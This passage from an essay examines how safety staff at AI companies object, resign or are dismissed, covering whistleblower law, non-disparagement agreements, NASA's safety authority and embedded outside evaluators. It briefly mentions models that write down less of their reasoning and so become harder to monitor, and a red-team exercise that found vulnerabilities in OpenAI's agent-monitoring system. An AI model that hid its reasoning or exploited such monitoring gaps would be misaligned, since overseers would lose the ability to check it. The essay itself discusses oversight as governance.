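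Carlsmith published these views before he joined Anthropic, partly so that nobody would take his move as full approval. He also arranged to write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He needs the company's approval only for what he writes about his work there. These are sensible defences against becoming cover, but they are incomplete, because far more people will learn that a well-known critic joined Anthropic than will read his reservations. He also admits that the company already employs a worryingly large share of the people who work on AI safety, and that he is adding to the problem.

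*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another argument against joining. It says the real test of a company is whether it would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop scaling, and that every major company fails this test. The post still credits Anthropic and DeepMind with important safety research. An employee could accept both judgements and stay, but she should then expect her research to be useful mainly to outsiders, who might use it to restrain the company.

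### What resignations changed

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 after a dispute over computing power, and OpenAI broke up his team. He said that safety had come second to "shiny products". Less than two weeks later, the board created a safety committee, the forerunner of the one that can now halt a release. Leike's criticism was at most one of several causes, since OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and had just lost its chief scientist. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, the same month, so his skills stayed in the industry.

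Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI was then pressing departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the practice, OpenAI ended it and released former staff from their agreements.

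This is the clearest effect of any of these resignations, because the agreements show what OpenAI would otherwise have kept doing. But it concerned what former employees could say and didn't directly make any model safer. Kokotajlo then founded a forecasting group and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about losing control of AI. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* uses him as an example of influence after leaving. It also says that current OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities got clarifications and commitments, so raising concerns from inside has also had results.

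Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter and planned to study poetry. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter attracted a great deal of attention, but it didn't accuse Anthropic of anything specific or ask it to change a policy, so managers had nothing to agree to or refuse. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The letter evidently didn't prevent that change, and it can't have caused it, because the company must already have been preparing it.

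Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how serious the risks were, while those at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He urged researchers not to put their heads down and tell themselves that it was happening anyway, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

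The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, and that he still held shares in OpenAI. Leaving before he received shares makes a selfish motive less likely, but his short time there limits what he could have seen. He said he hadn't personally watched Anthropic compromise on safety, so his warning is better evidence of what researchers fear than of misconduct at the company.

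Coxon was also a pretraining researcher, not a safety adviser, which changes the case for leaving. The company loses some restraint when a safety researcher quits, but in Coxon it lost someone who made its models more powerful. According to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he acknowledged that his departure wouldn't slow the race by itself. Its direct effect was at least in the direction he wanted.

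*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. An employee who can say this publicly and keep his job has more freedom than Ball ever used. Thomson would probably ask whether Hubinger had become Anthropic's favourite dove. Answering that would mean looking for decisions that changed after Hubinger objected, which outsiders can't do.

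It's also hard to trace any change at Anthropic to Coxon. He wanted agreements between American companies to control the pace of development, and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei had moved in that direction before Coxon left by signing the employees' letter in July that called for tools to control the pace. By late November neither company had agreed to stop training.

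These four resignations are unusual because they were public. Many more people must have left without explanation, and some owners may have made concessions to keep staff who were about to leave. But of these four, only Kokotajlo's was followed by a change that closely matched his complaint, which concerned a specific practice that OpenAI could end in a few days without slowing its research.

### What to decide before the dispute

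The officials Thomson described decided whether to speak once the argument was under way, and by then they could always find a reason to wait. An adviser can partly guard against this by writing down her limits when she takes the job. The examples here are for someone who tests models before release.

| Decision | What to settle in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Findings she will always raise in writing, however unwelcome | The model fails a test of honesty |
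| Refuse | Tasks she won't do even if a colleague will | Stating publicly that a model passed a test it failed |
| Leave | An event, or a number of overruled objections, that ends her stay | Managers release two models in a year over serious written objections without giving a reason |

To use the last row fairly, she needs to know whether she has any influence. She can write down what the owner plans to do before each objection, and what he did afterwards. Suppose she objects twelve times in a year and the plan changes nine times, but in seven of those cases customers or the company's lawyers had already asked for the same change. She probably influenced the other two decisions. That could easily justify staying if one of them prevented a dangerous release. If both concerned the wording of a report, and the company spent the year mentioning her team to regulators, she is probably providing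 more cover than restraint.

The list of things an adviser refuses to do should be short and shouldn't depend on such calculations. Arendt's question, whether an adviser could live with having done something, suits these cases because a clever person can always find a calculation that justifies agreeing. Most people would have ruled out writing a letter like Seneca's, which defended the murder of Agrippina, before they were asked to write it.

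An adviser can't foresee everything, so she may need to revise her limits. She should do this when there is no dispute, and discuss it with someone whose income doesn't depend on the company. 80,000 Hours advises keeping such friends and saving enough to quit. Savings also strengthen her voice, since Hirschman's threat of exit works only if the owner believes she can afford to leave. Carlsmith has told his readers that he would treat being unable to write what he wants as a strong reason to leave. But he hasn't set a date or a number, which makes his limit easy to reinterpret under pressure.

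She should also decide what she would say if she left. A general warning may help shift public opinion, but she has a better chance of changing the company if she names one practice, explains how she knows of it, and asks for something the owner could do within a month.

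## What protects an adviser who objects, and what makes the objection count?

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety and working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Their former colleagues have to guess which account is right before deciding what they can safely say.

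### The October dismissals

The dispute began over how much of a model's written reasoning people should be able to read. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer but write less down. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt.

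Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR had brought in Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers' Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete themselves. About a week later OpenAI called the researchers into separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

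The three say they never got a written explanation, and each heard a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang heard that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she wrote on X that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny leaking anything, and so does Greenblatt.

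OpenAI said on 9 October that it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. It also said the researchers had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published the evidence.

OpenAI was searching for a leak, which is a plausible motive for the dismissals unrelated to silencing critics. But no public evidence shows that any of the three researchers was the source. Their supporters find the different reasons for the dismissals suspicious, though a single investigation can find different violations by different people. Outsiders need to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed a product engineer who had used the same app to talk to the same person. The timing can't settle that, as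 with Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal, and the messages that might have shown which side was right were deleted.

Unclear rules are also riskier for safety staff than for most employees, even if nobody is retaliating. After a leak, a researcher who has to talk to auditors will have many more outside contacts to explain than an engineer who works only with colleagues.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his account. He says he received a formal warning for sending board members a memo that called the company's defences against theft badly inadequate. Months later, OpenAI dismissed him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers. He says he had removed the sensitive parts, and that OpenAI told him it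 was firing him rather than warning him again because of the memo. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure. If his account is right, the memo influenced the board, which pressed managers about security, and this angered the managers.

### What the law protects

The law that best fits these researchers is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than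 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can therefore examine the reason for a dismissal, which outsiders can't determine for the October dismissals, and it can order the company to hand over documents.

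The act is too new to know how well it works, but it has obvious gaps. METR isn't on the list of people an employee can report to, so the act wouldn't protect an employee for talking to its staff. A warning that future models may become hard to monitor might also be too general to count as reporting a specific danger. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law. Even an employee who wins her case may wait two years for the judgment. If her company releases a new model every three months, it will have released eight by then without her having a say.

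Federal protection depends on whether a safety problem falls under some other law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and it should cover Anthropic's staff now that the company has sold shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission also forbids private companies from stopping people who want to report to it. These rules would help a researcher whose employer lied to investors about safety, but not one whose employer was honest with investors about a reckless plan. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap by protecting staff who report that a company hasn't responded properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it.

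Since August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. If a company harms someone after a protected report, courts presume retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. The directive also protects people who go public when the authorities fail to respond in time or the public is in imminent danger, which makes it broader than California's act. But it too covers only reports of lawbreaking, and it will do little for the many OpenAI and Anthropic researchers who work in San Francisco.

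### Agreements not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements with departing staff forbade them to criticise the company or even to mention that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and so risked losing shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *openai exodus*. People who have just resigned know the company's recent decisions well and no longer have a job there to protect, so these terms silenced them when they could be most useful to outsiders.

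OpenAI's reversal removed that threat. A few weeks later, a group of current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to give up such agreements entirely and let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 publicly criticised the company about a week later. Under the old terms, they could have lost their shares for refusing to stay silent.

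But someone who is free to criticise may still be unable to show her evidence. Kokotajlo still had a duty of confidentiality after refusing the other agreement. The three researchers can say they worry about models whose reasoning is hard to read, but they can't describe OpenAI's designs. OpenAI can then deny the criticism without giving details, and the public has to decide whom it trusts more. California's act addresses part of this problem by forbidding contracts that block the reports it protects, though those reports go mostly to officials and managers, not the public.

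### A boss who doesn't answer for the launch

An adviser has less reason to tell her boss what he wants to hear if he isn't responsible for the product. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made this argument about NASA in 2003. Foam had struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch that January. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers didn't pursue the request, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The board found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have been required to show it was safe. It also found that NASA's safety staff were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check.

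The board proposed an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements, and nobody else could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an abnormal event and check that each shuttle was ready to launch.

One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's certification programme for submarines, which began in 1963 after the Thresher sank. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost only one since, the uncertified Scorpion in 1968. Better materials and training probably explain some of the improvement, but the record is much stronger than that of most safety reforms.

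NASA set up an authority of this kind in 2005 under its chief engineer, who chose engineers to rule on particular technical subjects. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon had it run mainly through the engineering departments of NASA's space centres. These departments didn't report to the programme managers, though the centres still relied on the programmes for much of their work.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the launch of the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. The objection didn't damage Scolese's career, and he later served as acting administrator for several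 months. Independence seems to have protected both men, and it made Griffin take public responsibility for the risk, but it didn't change his decision.

An AI company could copy this more easily than it could copy SUBSAFE, because engineers know far more about how submarine hulls fail than about how models fail. OpenAI has moved the other way by putting safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese. Hindustan Times reports that she wanted to keep METR from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Both were reasonable concerns. With a separate head of safety, one executive could have argued to the chief executive for access and another for secrecy. However, a separate department may learn about a model later, which is why OpenAI's Mark Chen defended the merger.

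OpenAI's board committee is independent of the product managers, and the three researchers addressed their letter to it and to other bodies. But staff also need a way to reach a board without their managers finding out. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the board's 2024 investigation of Sam Altman gave employees no confidential way to provide information. Aschenbrenner did reach the board, and says managers warned him for doing so.

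### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can see internal evidence without depending on the company for promotion. She can also confirm the facts behind an employee's objection, which makes it harder to dismiss as one person's opinion.

The two companies have kept the promise to different degrees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives Anthropic's terms. Two of OpenAI's four evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their own terms.

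| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the same access as the company's risk teams, except for customer data, privileged legal material and model designs | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
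| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions |

METR is also studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR quotes an outside researcher who complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the pilots but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers called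 the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. They are right if the programme is judged by what he said in September, though OpenAI is still letting in more outsiders than it had to.

There is already some evidence that outside reviewers find problems. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI redacted some of the findings. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, in October and November. It is too soon to know what either company changed as a result.

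Some of the pilots' terms limit how much a company can hide. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an unredacted copy of its findings will go to the board's safety committee. It is accepting computing and workspace from OpenAI but no other payment. However, OpenAI chooses the evaluators and approves their individual staff. An evaluator that hopes to return, as Transluce does for a longer study in early 2027, also has a reason not to annoy the company.

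The rules about conversations give little protection to an employee who wants to object. Suppose an engineer who isn't on OpenAI's approved list tells Apollo that her team dropped an important test. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing the claim with her in any detail. If Apollo can't prove the claim by other means, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, although it can say that OpenAI declined to do so. An engineer who is afraid of her manager will probably say nothing. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, which would address this problem.

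### Strength in numbers

Staff can also protect each other by objecting together. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had more than 1,300 signatories, including senior executives. If a company were willing to dismiss five people over such a letter and 500 of its staff had signed, each signatory on its staff would face a 1% risk of dismissal. A researcher making the same demand alone would not have this protection.

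The word "pacing" was Wang's, according to the dismissed researchers' letter. By mid-September Dario Amodei and Altman were both using it to call for slower development, so the letter may have given them a demand they could support without agreeing to stop. The letter's influence is hard to separate from the effects of the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which came days before the two executives spoke. Wang lost her job less than three months after she signed. Nothing public connects the two events, but her case shows that joining a large group doesn't protect someone the company suspects of something else.

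Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, argues that objectors have more power than they realise because AI companies are afraid of losing staff. Many employees want to do the right thing, and a company they come to see as the villain will struggle to keep or hire the people it needs. He says this kind of pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it.

Evidence from the labour market supports Wiblin. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, says competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. It also says researchers now influence their companies' political strategy. Wiblin's example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The draft would have stopped states from requiring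 AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After strong criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Because the draft shows what the company wanted before the criticism, the criticism almost certainly had some influence. But Wiblin's main objection was that the bill wouldn't let states halt a dangerous model, and he says the promised changes don't fix that.

This power is uneven, since a company will worry much more about losing a famous model designer than a policy analyst or a tester. Staff may also use it for something other than safety. In November 2023 about 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and they won within days. It was probably the most effective staff letter in the industry's history, and the employees used it against a board that was trying to restrain the chief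 executive.

The October dismissals are hard to reconcile with Wiblin's argument, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in one afternoon despite its fear of losing them. It may have been more afraid of leaks. But its response suggests that it cared what the remaining staff thought. It circulated a memo that "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, and promised to continue working with outside evaluators. It was already negotiating contracts with those evaluators, though, so the contracts were not a result of the researchers' letter.

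### Secrets an owner is entitled to keep

OpenAI had good reason to investigate a leak about Astra's design. A rival that learns which technique works can save months of research, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Anthropic also keeps its model designs from METR, despite giving METR much wider access. A leak could also make AI less safe, because other companies may copy the design if they learn that a model performs better when it writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he worries about such a race.

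Advisers also need to keep company plans confidential. Managers will show them an unfinished plan only if they expect it to stay inside the company, and an adviser who sees a plan late has little chance of changing it. A company that stops trusting its safety staff can withhold information from them without dismissing anyone.

An owner can also use the same rules to hide something embarrassing, but specific rules make this harder. Anthropic's agreement with METR lists the categories employees can't discuss, so they know they can talk about the rest. Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Korbak wants similar rules for all staff who deal with auditors. These could also cover which messaging apps staff may use.

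A dispute over a dismissal could go to someone who can see the confidential information without publishing it. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, could examine the evidence against the three researchers, hear their replies in private, and announce whether it supports the decision. The committee may not be the ideal judge, since its members also oversee the company, but they don't work for the managers who made the decision.

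Until such a procedure exists, an adviser can reduce her risk by getting written permission for outside contacts and keeping those conversations on approved systems. This may make her slower and more cautious than she would like, but it also leaves a record she can show to a court or a board and gives her employer fewer excuses to act against her.
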